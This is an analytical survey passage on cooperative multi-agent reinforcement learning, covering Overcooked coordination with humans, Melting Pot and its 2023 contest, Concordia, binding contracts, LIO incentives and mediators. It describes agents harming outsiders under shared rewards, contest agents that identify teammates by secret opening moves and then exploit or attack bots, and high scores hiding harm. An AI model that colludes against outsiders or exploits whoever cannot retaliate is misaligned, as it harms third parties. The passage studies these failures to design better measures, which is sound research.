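*Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) notes another limitation of the original kitchens. All five offer only onions and one recipe, so an agent has to work out where its partner is going but never what it is cooking. Gessler and colleagues' new version adds hidden information. In one of its kitchens, only one cook sees the recipe, and the other must infer it from the ingredients its partner carries.

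### The experiment with human partners

To train an agent for human partners, Carroll and colleagues first recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen. They trained a network to imitate the human players, then trained a reinforcement learning agent with that network as its partner. They compared this agent with one trained through self-play and one from a small population of agents that had trained together.

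Sixty people took part, each playing in all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent trained with the human imitation scored higher than both others in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the other two. Agent type significantly affected the score overall (F(2,224) = 6.49, p < .01), and the advantage of training with the human imitation over self-play was also significant (p = .01).

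This result depends partly on which games are included. Carroll and colleagues excluded 41 games. In many of these, people mostly watched the agent or got in its way, perhaps to see where it would fail. When the researchers put the uncooperative games back, the advantage over self-play just missed significance (p = .06). Some people will behave the same way with an agent released to the public, so the weaker result matters too.

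The failures fit the pattern of private conventions. In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agent used only one of the two pots, and sometimes waited beside it while the human filled the other. In Coordination Ring, it kept colliding with people until they gave way. People learned to work around these habits during a game, which raised the joint score. The score therefore understates the problem, because it doesn't show which cook had to adapt.

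### Training with many partners

Recording people is expensive, and Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, found a way to do without it. Their method, fictitious co-play, has three steps:

1. Train 32 agents separately by self-play in the same kitchen. They differ only in their networks' random starting values, but this is enough for them to arrive at different conventions.
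2. Keep three versions of each agent: one from before training, one from the point where it earned half its final reward, and the finished one. This gives 96 partners of varying skill.
3. Train a new agent with partners drawn at random from this pool. The partners no longer learn, so the new agent has to adapt to them.

The unskilled versions were essential. The table shows how many soups a pair delivered per game, averaged over five kitchens, when the new agent had trained with all three versions and when it had trained with only the finished ones.

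| Test partner | All three versions | Finished versions only |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human play | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Unfamiliar self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

An agent trained only with experts has presumably never had to do more than its share of the work. The early versions require no extra training, because training each finished agent already produces them.

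Strouse and colleagues then had 114 people play 20 one-minute games each, with different agents and kitchens. Teams with the fictitious co-play agent delivered more soups than teams with a self-play agent, an agent from a jointly trained population or an agent trained with a model that imitates humans (p < .001 for each comparison). People also preferred the fictitious co-play agent to all three. It used both pots almost equally, as people do, while the other agents strongly favored one.

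A pool of self-play agents covers only some of the partners an agent might meet. *PopGen* (2026) tested agents with partners that do only part of the job. When its partner served soup but never fetched onions, a self-play agent never fetched any either. Fictitious co-play agents concentrated on plating and did little when their partner was already plating. An agent trained with PopGen's more varied partners put about five onions in the pot per game.

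Another weakness is that partners with fixed habits teach an agent only to follow. *ConventionPlay* (2026) adds training partners that can each follow several conventions but not all of them. The agent learns to find out which conventions its partner can follow and to steer it toward the best one they share. It outperformed existing methods with partners that could follow more than one convention. Steering suits this game because both cooks are trying to make the same soups, but an agent could also steer a partner that has a different goal.

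### Training in many kitchens

The other remedy keeps the partner the same and changes the kitchen. Carroll and colleagues suggested in 2019 that training one agent on arbitrary layouts might force it to learn more general ways of coordinating. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025), Jha, Carvalho and colleagues tested the idea with a program that can generate up to 1.16 × 10¹⁷ kitchens. The program takes the walls of one of the five original kitchens, places pots, onions, dishes and serving counters at random, and sometimes rotates the result. It also ensures that the cooks can reach what they need.

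A single agent then trains with a copy of itself across these kitchens for 3 billion steps. Walking to the third square from the left earns no reward once the pot has moved. An agent does better by learning what pots and onions are for, which also helps when a partner takes an unexpected route. In Counter Circuit, Jha and colleagues found one self-play agent that circled clockwise and another that circled counterclockwise. The two struggled when paired, but an agent trained across kitchens could work with either.

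Its training excluded the five original kitchens, but it still outscored agents trained specifically for those kitchens when each agent played with unfamiliar partners trained by its own method. In 100 newly generated kitchens, the fictitious co-play agents scored zero, as did agents trained with E3T, a single-kitchen method in which the partner acts partly at random.

The results with people were more mixed. Eighty people played in Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit, kitchens that were new to the agent trained across kitchens but familiar to the other agents. The agent trained across kitchens scored higher than the self-play and fictitious co-play agents, but lower than E3T. People still rated it as more adaptive, less frustrating and more enjoyable than E3T, and it collided with them least often. Jha and colleagues observed that it moved out of people's way even when this lost points,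 and suggest that it had learned a general norm of avoiding collisions.

Further training in a single kitchen can undo some of this generality. Another 100 million steps in one of the original kitchens raised the agent's score there but lowered its score in new ones.

### Varying both

The two remedies address different gaps, so combining them is an obvious next step.

| Training partner | One kitchen | Many kitchens |
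|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | Self-play | Cross-environment cooperation |
| A varied pool | Fictitious co-play | Cross-environment co-play |

In their first attempt, Jha and colleagues combined generated kitchens with E3T's partly random partners. This method scored 28 with unfamiliar partners in the original kitchens, compared with 131 for generated kitchens alone. They suspect that the extra noise required a larger network and longer training.

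Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, got the combination to work. They trained six agents separately across generated kitchens, kept early, middle and late versions of each, and then trained a new agent with this pool, again across generated kitchens. The new agent also had to predict the kitchen's state after the next step. That state depends partly on what its partner does, so the network had to learn something about the partner as well as the kitchen. Without the prediction task, scores with unfamiliar partners were clearly lower.

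Zhang and colleagues also found that training agents across varied kitchens does not eliminate private conventions. When they placed these agents in a corner of Coordination Ring holding an onion, some preferred to go clockwise and others counterclockwise. They also tested a simpler game in which two agents must meet at one of two goals. When both the partner and the goal locations were new, an agent trained only across environments earned about half as much as one trained with the combined method.

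The combined method also adjusts to its partner's skill. In one situation, the nearer pot holds one onion and the farther pot holds two. With a skilled partner, the agent drops its onion in the nearer pot and leaves the partner to add the last one. With an unskilled partner, it tends to walk to the farther pot and complete that soup itself.

In a study with 73 people, the combined method scored higher than five others, including fictitious co-play and cross-environment cooperation. Participants also rated it as more adaptive and as getting in their way less often. But the study covered only the Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit layouts, and it did not include E3T, which had scored highest with people in Jha and colleagues' experiment.

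Work on language models in Overcooked consists mainly of benchmarks, such as *Collab-Overcooked* (2025), *VS-Bench* (2025) and *DuoCook* (2026), which test existing models rather than train them with unfamiliar partners. The clash between the two fine-tuned driving models showed that conventions could be a problem for language models too.

### What the shared reward leaves out

All these agents learn to help deliver as many soups as possible, but not to help a partner who has a different goal. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen that also has tomatoes, and a human who prefers to cook with them. The team's reward did not include this preference, and the fictitious co-play agent ignored it, adding onions to the tomato soup and making it worth nothing. Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not guarantee that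 an agent will respect its partner's preferences or welfare.

Overcooked has nobody outside the team, so high scores are no evidence that agents would avoid harming an outsider. Training may even make harm more likely, because every soup belongs to the team and an agent earns 20 points for finishing what somebody else started. Suppose a third cook, C, is working in the same kitchen on its own orders. If C fills a pot and A serves the soup, as it would for a teammate, A and B gain 20 points and C loses a soup. An agent that is better at spotting unfinished work might therefore take more from C.

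A collision usually delays both cooks, so a team has a selfish reason to walk around C. It has no such reason to leave C's pot alone. The politeness that Jha and colleagues observed might therefore carry over to avoiding collisions with outsiders, but not to leaving their pots alone.

### Adding an outsider to the kitchen

To test this, a designer could add C to an existing kitchen and reward it separately for its own deliveries, while A and B keep their shared reward. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), part of a suite better known for games with conflicting interests, includes a nine-cook kitchen that would be a good place to start. The kitchen has a passage that only one cook can use at a time, and one test includes a cook that expects everyone else to move aside. That cook would become an outsider if its soups no longer counted toward the others' reward.

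The main measurement compares the number of soups C delivers with the number it would deliver if the team did nothing. It is better to calculate this baseline with A and B out of the kitchen than with them standing still. In a corridor one square wide, two motionless cooks block C completely, so even a very harmful team would look harmless by comparison.

Suppose C delivers 6 soups per game when alone, and that A and B can behave in two ways.

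| What A and B do | Their soups | C's soups | Harm to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use every pot and serve any soup | 12 | 1 | 5 |
| Keep to their own pots | 9 | 5 | 1 |

As with the shortcut, the shared reward is higher for the option that is worse for the three together. When A and B keep to their own pots, they deliver 3 fewer soups and C delivers 4 more, so C's deliveries would need a weight above three quarters in the reward for that option to score higher. C would still lose 1 soup from sharing the space, and a designer would have to decide whether to accept that loss.

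Counting collisions would be a poor substitute for counting C's deliveries. If C learns to give way, as Carroll and colleagues' human players did, collisions become rare but C still delivers fewer soups.

The experiment would also have to distinguish harm caused by clumsiness from harm caused by indifference. Gessler and colleagues' results suggest that A and B might harm C only because they had never seen a third cook. Training three teams would help separate these causes: one without C, one with C present but unrewarded, and one whose reward includes C's deliveries. If the second team did less harm than the first, unfamiliarity was part of the cause. If it did more, the team had learned to take advantage of C. Comparing the second and third teams would show the effect of including C's deliveries in the reward.

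All three teams would then need to be tested in unfamiliar kitchens with outsiders who have different habits and skills, because a team could learn to leave one cook's pot alone and still take soup from the next cook it met.

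## Melting Pot: testing whether learned cooperation holds among strangers

Melting Pot is a test suite from the AI company DeepMind that puts trained agents into games with agents they have never met. The Overcooked experiments did this too, but all players in them shared one reward. Most Melting Pot games have mixed incentives, so a stranger may free ride or retaliate, and the agent under test may be able to raise its own reward by lowering the stranger's.

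### A familiar world with unfamiliar players

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced the suite and its vocabulary. A substrate is the game world, including its map, objects and rules. The focal population is the group of agents under test, which can train in the substrate for as long as their designer likes. The background population is a group of other agents, called bots, which the suite's designers train separately and hold back until the test. A scenario combines a substrate with a background population and some of the focal agents. No agent learns during a scenario, so the focal agents must interact with unfamiliar bots using the policies they already have.

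The first version had 21 substrates and about 85 scenarios. *Melting Pot 2.0* has more than 50 substrates and more than 250 scenarios, and also supports games in which players have different roles.

In resident mode, focal agents outnumber the bots, and in visitor mode the bots outnumber them. Leibo and colleagues explain the need for both with the example of a self-driving car manufacturer, which cannot know in advance whether its cars will be rare or make up most of the traffic. The first version also included tests in which every player was a copy of the same agent. These tests expose agents that rely on others to do unrewarded work.

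To make a bot behave in a particular way, the designers reward it for chosen events, such as cleaning, instead of the game's own points. They build more complicated bots by joining several learned behaviors with a short program. One such bot cleans the river in Cleanup only while other players are cleaning. The designers watch each candidate for 10 to 30 episodes and reject any that do not behave as intended. Adding a scenario this way takes much less work than building a new game.

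The main score is the average return of the m focal players:

S = (1/m) · Σ Rᵢ, summed over focal players only

The score does not include the bots' returns. To make games comparable, the designers rescale it so that the worst agent gets 0 and the best gets 1. The worst is usually an agent that acts at random, and the best is usually an "exploiter" trained on the test scenario itself. The rescaled scores can be misleading. In a game called Coins, the random agent loses so many points that every trained agent appears to do well, although none learned to cooperate. In the cooking games, the random agent outscored all the trained ones when the bots were skilled cooks, because it stayed out of their way.

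### Hosts and visitors at the river

Two Cleanup scenarios show what the modes test. Cleaning the river still earns no reward, but Melting Pot's version of the game has seven players, and a hit from the beam removes a player for 50 steps.

In the resident scenario, four focal agents play with three bots that eat apples and never clean. If the focal agents give up cleaning in response, the orchard stops producing. *Melting Pot 2.0* describes a better solution in which all four clean at once. Apples then grow so quickly that the free riders cannot eat them all before the cleaners get back. A population that relies on one or two specialist cleaners is likely to fail, because the test draws focal players at random and may leave the specialists out.

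In the visitor scenario, three focal agents join four bots that spend most of their time cleaning, seldom eat, and do not react if the focal agents never help. The focal agents should eat, which is also best for all seven players together, since the bots leave most of the apples and the river needs no more cleaners.

A population has to adapt to the other players to do well in both scenarios, because an agent that always cleans does badly as a visitor and a group that always eats does badly as residents. But the visitor scenario alone doesn't show whether an agent has noticed the bots cleaning, since an agent that never cleans would do well there too.

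### How the tested learners did

Leibo and colleagues used three learning algorithms to train agents for a billion steps each. Each algorithm had a selfish version, which maximized the agent's own return, and a prosocial version, which maximized the group's average return. They left out the prosocial version in games of pure conflict, where that average is always zero. The selfish agents did better overall when they met strangers. *Melting Pot 2.0* reports the same for its larger suite, with considerable variation between games.

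Prosocial training was most useful in Cleanup. In both versions of the suite, only prosocial agents learned to play the game significantly better than at random. In the second version, they also did best in a prisoner's dilemma game, in Stag Hunt and on two Harvest maps.

In the first version, however, some prosocial agents had done poorly with strangers in Stag Hunt. In this game, players gather "stag" or "hare" resources before they meet. Two players with stag earn 4 each. A player with hare earns 2 whatever the other has, while a player with stag who meets one with hare earns nothing, loses the encounter and is removed from play for 200 steps. Prosocial agents trained with two of the algorithms did about as well as selfish ones within their own group, but their scores with strangers fell much closer to the random agent's. Leibo and colleagues explain that these agents had learned only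 to cooperate, so defectors, who bring hare, could exploit them.

The same drop occurred in Bach or Stravinsky, where two players must make the same choice but prefer different ones. Leibo and colleagues give the same explanation, but it fits this game less well. Each bot always chose Bach or always chose Stravinsky, so a visitor only had to follow it. The failure to do so looks more like a result of private conventions, as in Overcooked, than of exploitation by defectors.

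Prosocial training can also produce "lazy agents", which do little because shared rewards create a credit assignment problem. Leibo and colleagues see signs of this in the cooking games and in Chemistry, where players carry molecules around to keep reactions going. The evidence from cooking is weak, because the selfish agents did not learn to cook either. The designers had left out the extra rewards for intermediate steps that most Overcooked researchers use. Chemistry provides stronger evidence, because some selfish agents did well there.

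### The 2023 contest

DeepMind and the Cooperative AI Foundation then opened the problem to outside teams. Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Melting Pot Contest*, report that more than 600 people took part. They competed in four games:

- Cleanup
- an eight-player game based on the prisoner's dilemma
- Allelopathic Harvest, where 16 players prefer different colors of berry but all berries ripen faster if everyone plants the same color
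- Territory: Rooms, where nine players earn points by claiming walls, and can break into each other's rooms and remove each other from the game permanently

Teams could practice on 22 public scenarios. The organizers then tested the 23 finalists on 51 scenarios they had held back, and eight teams beat the best result from *Melting Pot 2.0*.

Trivedi and colleagues define cooperative intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve its goals while promoting social welfare, which they measure as the total return of all players. The ranking, however, used only the average return of the focal players. The organizers chose scenarios in which agents could do well while promoting social welfare, but doing well did not necessarily require promoting it.

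According to the *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report*, Marlshmallows, one of the leading teams, wrote fixed rules for each game instead of training a network. In Territory: Rooms, its agents began with a set sequence of turns and shots, and treated any neighbor that did not perform the sequence as a bot. After 70 steps, they began breaking through walls to claim more territory and attacked any bots they could reach. In the prisoner's dilemma game, they preferred the resources that count as defection.

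Other teams had similar ideas. The team rookie, which combined a trained network with prewritten rules, used opening moves to identify teammates in Territory: Rooms and thought players there should be "extremely aggressive". Tess-v1 gave its learners 1 point for killing another agent and 0.75 for capturing a wall. MeltingTeam believed the ideal policy in the prisoner's dilemma game was to cooperate with focal agents and defect against bots. It found no reliable way to tell them apart, so it trained its agents to cooperate with everyone.

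In one Cleanup scenario, the bots cleaned whenever a focal agent did. The focal agents lined up to recognize each other, got the bots to start cleaning, and then left to eat apples. Agents like these cooperate well with each other but treat outsiders as obstacles or free labor. Teams could do this without breaking a rule because the ranking did not count what happened to the bots.

The organizers drew mixed conclusions about generalization. They regarded the eight teams that scored above the baseline as progress, but all eight submissions they analyzed showed low ability in the prisoner's dilemma game and in Allelopathic Harvest. They also described a case in which coordination within the focal group led to antisocial outcomes. After comparing the focal agents' returns with the bots', they argued for using other measures alongside the focal average.

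The success of fixed rules is another reason for caution. Every team knew the four games in advance and only the other players were new, so a good score could come from a programmer's understanding of the game rather than from cooperative skills an agent had learned.

Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, tried to separate cooperative ability from the score. All five authors had also worked on the contest report. They labeled each scenario with the prosocial abilities it required, then used a statistical model to estimate each submission's abilities from its results. In the model, an agent is more likely to succeed the further its ability exceeds what the scenario requires.

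The top submissions were more likely to score highly in scenarios that required no prosocial ability, and some lower-scoring submissions showed stronger cooperative abilities. Tešić and colleagues also note that the winner used hard-coded policies and suggest that at least one top team may have optimized for situations where cooperation was unnecessary. Their estimates depend on the labels, which they say need refining.

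### How a high score can hide harm

In Coins, two players collect coins, half in each player's color. A player earns 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's color, the other player loses 2 points. In one scenario, the other player is a bot that collects only coins of its own color. *Melting Pot 2.0* states that the agent being tested gets its highest score in this scenario by ignoring color.

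Suppose 20 coins of each color appear, and a focal agent that ignores color takes all of its own coins and half of the bot's.

| What the focal agent takes | Focal return (the score) | Bot's return | Total | Harm to the bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own color only | 20 | 20 | 40 | 0 |
| Any coin it can reach | 30 | −10 | 20 | 30 |

In the second row, the bot collects 10 coins but loses 2 points for each of the 10 that the focal agent takes, so it ends with −10. It would have earned 20 if the focal agent had done nothing, so the harm measured against inaction is 30. The same coin-taking that causes this harm also raises the score by half.

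In other Coins scenarios, the bots retaliate, so the focal agent scores highest by taking only coins of its own color. An agent maximizing its average score across all the scenarios would therefore learn which partners retaliate and steal from the rest. It would look cooperative in most of the tests but get its best scores from the partners least able to retaliate.

The bots' average return would reveal this, since in the example it falls from 20 to −10. Leibo and colleagues call it the background per-capita return and proposed it as a secondary measure that could indicate how trained agents might affect people. They kept the focal average as the main score because they wanted a simple measure for comparing algorithms. *Melting Pot 2.0* points out that the obvious alternative, the total return of all players, is always zero in games of pure conflict.

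Leibo and colleagues found that bots earned more on average with the prosocial version of each algorithm than with the selfish version, although the selfish agents had done better on the main score. The exceptions were Chemistry and the cooking games, where prosocial agents had not learned to do their part.

This is encouraging because the prosocial agents' reward covered only the agents they trained with, yet the bots, which were outsiders, also benefited. But the bots occupied the same positions in the game as the agents' former teammates, so the result is weaker evidence about outsiders of a different kind. Some of the benefit may also have come from bots exploiting generous partners. In Chicken, prosocial agents greatly raised the bots' average return but made returns slightly less equal among them, probably because not every bot found a prosocial agent to exploit. Leibo and colleagues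 also left out resident scenarios, where the bots are in the minority and a hostile group could do them the most damage.

The bots' average return would need some refinement as a measure of harm:

- **A baseline.** A low return does not show who caused it. In the resident Cleanup scenario, the three free riders would earn nothing without the focal agents, because nobody would clean. A fall from what they earn with generous hosts is therefore not harm measured against inaction.
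- **Bots with something to lose.** The altruistic bots in the visitor scenario seldom eat, so their return in apples would stay low however the visitors behaved. Their designers trained them to clean, and the game's points do not measure how well they achieve that goal.
- **Losses for each bot.** An average can hide one large loss. Leibo and colleagues also measured equality among the bots, but their formula treats negative returns as zero. Two bots with returns of 10 and −10 get the same equality score, 0.5, as two with 10 and 0.

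A better report would list each bot's return alongside its return in a matching run without the focal agents, and give the largest loss as well as the average.

### Concordia: the same test in language

The contest's 2024 successor replaced grid games with conversation. Its platform, Concordia, uses language models to run text-based worlds, which the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest 2024* page compares to tabletop role-playing games. Players describe what they want to do, and a program called the Game Master determines what happens and what each player observes.

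*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes the contest's design and results. The contest had five environments: Pub Coordination, Haggling, State Formation, Labor Collective Action and Reality Show. Each used both resident and visitor modes, with background characters such as naive altruists, stubborn players and conditional cooperators.

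Teams wrote code around a language model rather than training one. The code could store memories, do calculations or enforce rules before the model chose an action. This format kept teams with larger budgets from winning simply by using a stronger model. Teams could develop their agents on public scenarios, but the final scenarios and characters were new to them. The organizers ranked the agents on the new scenarios, then had the top five play with each other to decide the winner.

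Some agents had moderate success in negotiation, but they struggled in complex situations where they had to persuade others or enforce a norm. These agents used language models from 2024 or earlier, so the results are a poor guide to what current models can do. The weakness in norm enforcement still matters for preventing harm, because a group that cannot enforce its norms has little protection against a member who breaks them.

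Smith and colleagues' scoring method differs from Melting Pot's. The designers divide the possible strategies in each scenario into cooperative and non-cooperative ones, and the score depends on the proportion of all players, including background characters, who cooperate together. This avoids comparing one player's gains with another's losses. It also prevents an agent from raising its score by defecting against a cooperator, which it can do in Coins.

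But the method measures the proportion of players who cooperate and doesn't measure how much any player loses. If nine players out of ten cooperate, the proportion is 0.9 whether the tenth loses 1 point or 100. The method also depends on the designers' judgment of what counts as cooperation.

The choice of scenarios leaves a larger gap. Smith and colleagues designed them so that an agent can achieve its own goal only by finding gains it shares with others. They are a good test of whether an agent can cooperate when it benefits from doing so, but they don't test whether the same agent would leave others' goals alone when it could do better by harming them, as in the Coins scenario with a bot that never retaliates.

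## Binding contracts: letting agents agree to pay each other

A binding contract lets an agent pay others not to act in ways that would harm it. Each agent keeps its own reward, so the designer doesn't have to decide how much each should care about the others. Instead, the designer changes the environment's rules so that agents can agree on payments and can't back out of them. In Coins, a player who takes the other player's coin gains 1 point, and the coin's owner loses 2. If the owner paid the other player 1.5 points for each coin left alone, both would be half a point better off.

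### The contract stage

Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues (2024), in *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, add a stage before an ordinary Markov game:

1. One agent, the proposer, offers a contract that specifies who pays whom, how much and under what conditions.
2. The other agents accept or refuse.
3. If they accept, the environment makes the payments whenever the conditions hold. If they refuse, everyone plays the original game.

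Under an accepted contract, agent i receives this reward at each step:

rᵢ′ = rᵢ(s, a) + tᵢ(s, a), where t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ = 0

Here s is the state of the environment, a is the list of all the agents' actions, and tᵢ is the reward agent i receives under the contract, or gives up if tᵢ is negative. The transfers sum to zero, so a contract moves reward between agents without creating any.

In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a suitable contract would make a player who defects against a cooperator pay the cooperator 1 point. Defecting against a cooperator then earns 0.5, while cooperating earns 1. Against a defector, cooperating earns 0.5 and defecting earns 0. Cooperating is now better in both cases, and if both players cooperate, neither pays anything. Any payment above half a point would also make cooperating better in both cases.

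### Why selfish agents reach the best total

Haupt and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If the game is fully observable and the agents can choose from a rich enough range of contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium of the game with contracts achieves the highest possible total return. An equilibrium is a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, this is true from every point in the game, including points the agents never reach, which rules out threats that an agent would not carry out.

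The argument is simplest with two agents. Let V be the return agent 2 expects if it refuses the contract, and W* the highest total return the two can achieve together.

- Agent 2 will accept any contract that gives it more than V.
- Agent 1 can therefore offer a contract that prescribes the best joint policy, imposes a large fine for departing from it, and leaves agent 2 with slightly more than V. Agent 1 keeps the rest, which is almost W* − V.
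- Now suppose there were an equilibrium with a lower total, W. Agent 2 would still get at least V, because it could refuse, so agent 1 would get at most W − V. Agent 1 could do better by offering the contract above, so this cannot be an equilibrium.

The proposer keeps whatever is left after the other agent's share, so it has a selfish reason to make the total as large as possible and ends up with nearly all the gain.

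The theorem depends on each of its assumptions. It requires full observability because a contract can fine a departure from the agreed policy only if the departure is visible. When agents see only part of the state, Haupt and colleagues prove the weaker result that a richer range of contracts leads to higher welfare. The theorem also assumes that one agent proposes a contract, which takes effect only if the others accept. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2005 result by the economists Jackson and Wilkie that side payments do not produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma if each player can commit to them unilaterally. Finally, the theorem assumes that contracts are enforced. A simulator can move reward between agents without their help, but companies that own different agents would need a court or a payment system.

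### Who pays for C's safety

Suppose A and B act as one player, the team, and C can make a contract with them. If C pays the team p points to go the long way, the team earns 8 + p instead of 10, and C earns 6 − p instead of nothing. Both gain if p is between 2 and 6.

The theorem implies that the agents will reach an agreement, but the price depends on who proposes it. The table leaves out the small extra amount needed to persuade the other side. Harm is measured against what would happen if the whole team did nothing.

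| Rule | Team | C | Total | Harm to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 10 | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| C proposes and pays 2 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 2 |
| The team proposes and charges 6 | 14 | 0 | 14 | 6 |
| The team needs C's consent for the shortcut | 8 | 6 | 14 | 0 |

When the team proposes the contract, C's work survives, but C is no better off than if the team had ruined it. The contract works like protection money, and a designer who looked only at the total of 14 would miss this.

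The last row changes what happens if the two sides fail to agree. The team would have to offer C more than 6 points for a shortcut worth only 2 to the team, so it goes the long way and C pays nothing. A designer who wants to prevent harm, and not just waste, therefore has to decide before bargaining starts what each agent is entitled to.

Subgame perfection gives C some protection against empty threats. If the shortcut earned the team only 7, C could refuse to pay, because the team would choose the long way anyway. But a team that finds a profitable shortcut can raise its return from 8 to as much as 14 by getting C to pay it not to take the shortcut. This gives the team a reason to look for profitable ways of harming C.

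### What the experiments tested

Contracts are hard to learn by trial and error because agents must learn which contracts to accept and how to play under them at the same time. Early in training, even a good contract may bring little reward because the agents don't yet know how to play under it, so they may learn to refuse it. Haupt and colleagues address this with Multi-Objective Contract Augmentation Learning, in which agents first practice under many different contracts and then learn which ones to propose and accept.

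Haupt and colleagues tested the method in one-move games and in longer games that simulate traffic, pollution and the use of a shared resource. The traffic game, Emergency Merge, is the closest to the case of A, B and C. Cars approaching a merge can delay an ambulance behind them, and the ambulance loses much more from the delay than the cars would lose by giving way. An earlier version of the work, *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (2022), reported that standard learning algorithms found socially optimal policies when agents could make contracts.

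The agents had less to learn than the theorem might suggest. Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023) point out in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that the contracting algorithm is given the condition for payment and learns only the amount. In a game like Cleanup, the designer therefore already knows that cleaning is the act to pay for. So the experiments are evidence that selfish agents can find a payment that works, but not that they can discover which acts to pay for.

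In *Mitigating Generative Agent Social Dilemmas*, Yocum, Christoffersen and colleagues (2023) tried contracts with language-model agents in the video game Minecraft and found preliminary evidence that the contracts improved outcomes.

### Leaving C out

A contract does not protect C if C cannot sign it. A and B already prefer the shortcut when they share a reward, and a contract between them gives them no reason to change.

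A contract that excludes C can even cause harm that would not otherwise happen. Suppose A and B now have individual rewards, and the shortcut works only if A helps. The long way earns A and B 4 each, while the shortcut earns A 1 and B 9.

| What happens | A | B | C | A and B together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long way | 4 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Shortcut, no payment | 1 | 9 | 0 | 10 |
| Shortcut, B pays A 4 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 |

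Without a contract, A refuses to help B because it would lose 3 points, so C's work is safe. With a contract, B can give A between 3 and 5 points for helping, which leaves A and B better off but C worse off.

This does not contradict the theorem, because the theorem's total includes only the players in the game. For A and B, 10 is the best possible total, and their contract achieves it. Tewolde and colleagues give a similar warning about all the methods they study. They say cooperation may be undesirable for society if the cooperating agents disregard everyone else's interests, and give collusion as an example.

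Letting C sign may not be enough either, because C also needs something to pay with. In the example, it pays out of the 6 points it saves, but a person cannot always hand over part of what they would lose. Tewolde and colleagues illustrate this with an item that is worth more to its owner than to anyone else because the owner is emotionally attached to it. A representative could sign for outsiders who cannot bargain for themselves, but would need either money to pay the team or the authority to forbid the shortcut.

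### Payments without an agreement

Agents can also learn to reward each other without negotiating. In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020), each agent has a second network, an incentive function, alongside its policy. This network takes the agent's observation and the other agents' actions as input and outputs a reward for each of the others.

Ordinary reinforcement learning is poorly suited to training this network. A payment affects the recipient's behavior only after the recipient has learned from it, which usually takes several episodes, while the giver is learning from the reward within a single episode. Yang and colleagues' method, LIO, deals with the delay in four steps:

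1. The agents play an episode and reward each other.
2. Each recipient updates its policy, using both its reward from the game and the rewards it received from others.
3. The agents play another episode with their updated policies.
4. Each giver adjusts its incentive function to increase its own game reward in the second episode, minus a cost for the rewards it gave in the first.

The giver estimates its influence with the chain rule from calculus. Let ηᵢ be the parameters of agent i's incentive function, θⱼ′ the parameters of agent j's updated policy, and Jᵢ agent i's expected return from the game.

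∇Jᵢ = Σⱼ (∂θⱼ′/∂ηᵢ)ᵀ · ∂Jᵢ/∂θⱼ′

The first factor measures how agent i's payments changed what j learned, and the second measures how that change affected agent i's return.

Yang and colleagues demonstrated the method in a game called Escape Room. An agent earns 10 points for leaving through a door, but the door opens only if enough other agents pull a lever, and each agent that pulls it loses 1 point. With two agents, the best possible total is 9, and LIO agents came close to it across 20 runs. They also came close to the maximum of 8 with three agents, two of which had to pull the lever. Ordinary learners ended with a negative total, while those that could pay each other as one of their normal actions succeeded in some runs and failed in others.

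In a two-agent version of Cleanup, one LIO agent specialized in cleaning, while the other ate almost all the apples and paid the cleaner. The pair collected more than agents with the inequality penalties described earlier, but the test may have been too easy. *D3C* (2020) notes that apples grew back quickly in this version and that agents could face in only one direction. Yang and colleagues had reported that ordinary learners failed to reach the highest total there, but ordinary learners did reach it in the *D3C* experiments.

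In LIO, unlike in a contract, recipients cannot refuse a payment. The cost of paying is used only to train the giver's incentive function and is not subtracted from the reward that trains its policy. LIO payments can therefore increase the total reward in the system, while contract payments only transfer reward between agents.

Yang and colleagues leave open how to stop an agent from using payments to exploit others. In their experiments with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two LIO agents learned to cooperate and came close to the best joint reward of −2. But when one LIO agent played with an ordinary learner, it paid its partner to cooperate while it defected, and the joint reward fell to about −3. Payments could also harm outsiders. B could pay A to help with the shortcut, and neither agent's objective would count C's loss.

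### Mediators and public rules

A mediator is a program that acts on behalf of any agents that choose to commit to it. In the prisoner's dilemma, it can cooperate if both players commit and defect for a player who commits alone. With the payoffs used earlier, two committed players earn 1 each. If one commits and the other defects, both earn 0, the same as if both had defected. Committing is therefore never worse than defecting, and it is better if the other player commits too.

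Ivanov and colleagues train the mediator alongside the agents and reward it with the sum of the committed agents' rewards. When the mediator maximized only this sum, agents sometimes refused to commit, either because its plan was bad for them or because they could exploit those that had committed. Ivanov and colleagues therefore added constraints that encourage the mediator to make committing worthwhile for each agent. They also found that the mediator could achieve more when agents had to commit for several steps at a time.

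A mediator's reward leaves out anyone who has not committed, so if A and B commit and C does not, the mediator takes the shortcut. Including C's reward does not solve the problem, because the mediator would then choose the long way, and A and B would do better to act on their own. A mediator can choose actions but cannot compensate A and B by moving reward to them from C, as a contract can.

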